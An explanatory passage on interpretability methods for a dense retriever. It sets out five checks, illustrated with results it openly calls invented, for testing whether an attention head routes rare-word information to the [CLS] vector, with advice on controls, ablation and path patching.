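Suppose BertViz shows a heavy line from [CLS] to "snowfall" in head 4.2 of a retriever with [CLS] pooling. The user suspects that this head passes information about rare words to [CLS] and that the score depends on it. The table lists five checks, with invented results that would support this idea.

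| Check | Invented result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 1,000 documents | Rare words get 2.1 times the weight of common words | Descriptive: the head tends to favour rare words |
| Repeat with the model before fine-tuning | The ratio is 1.1 | Descriptive: the preference grew during fine-tuning |
| Compare relevant and non-relevant documents | Query words get 9% of the weight in relevant documents and 6% in others | Descriptive: the pattern is associated with relevance |
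| Delete "snowfall" | The score falls by 2.0, compared with 0.3 for a typical word | Importance: the score depends on the word |
| Ablate head 4.2 and delete "snowfall" again | The score now falls by only 0.8 | Mechanism: part of the word's effect depends on the head |

The average should compare words within the same document, because weights get smaller as texts get longer. It should also account for position, since a head that favours early words will seem to favour names if writers put names first. Reporting the same ratio for every other head shows whether 4.2 is unusual.

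To compare the retriever with the model before fine-tuning, the user needs the exact weights from which fine-tuning started and the same input texts. A head may still matter even if its attention pattern has not changed, because later layers could have learned to use it.

In a dual encoder, any difference between relevant and non-relevant documents must come from the documents themselves or from which of their words appear in the query. The documents in the two groups should therefore be similar in length and contain similar numbers of query words. It also helps to use each document twice, once with a query it answers and once with a query that shares some of its words but that it does not answer.

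Deleting a word shifts the position of every later token, so it also helps to replace the word with a neutral one of the same token length. The fall in the score matters most if it is large compared with the score gap to the next-ranked document. To test whether attention weights indicate importance in general, the user can delete heavily and lightly weighted words from many documents and check whether deleting the heavily weighted ones lowers the score more. The same test works for integrated gradients.

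For the last check, mean ablation is the safer choice. If one network encodes both texts, the user should ablate the head only for the document and keep the original query vector. A lower score after ablation shows that the score depends on the head, but not that the head carries information about "snowfall". The last check therefore measures the effect of deleting the word both with and without the head. In the invented example, 1.2 of the original 2.0 points depend on head 4.2. The user should repeat the test with other heads and documents, and can then use path patching to trace the route to the final [CLS] vector.
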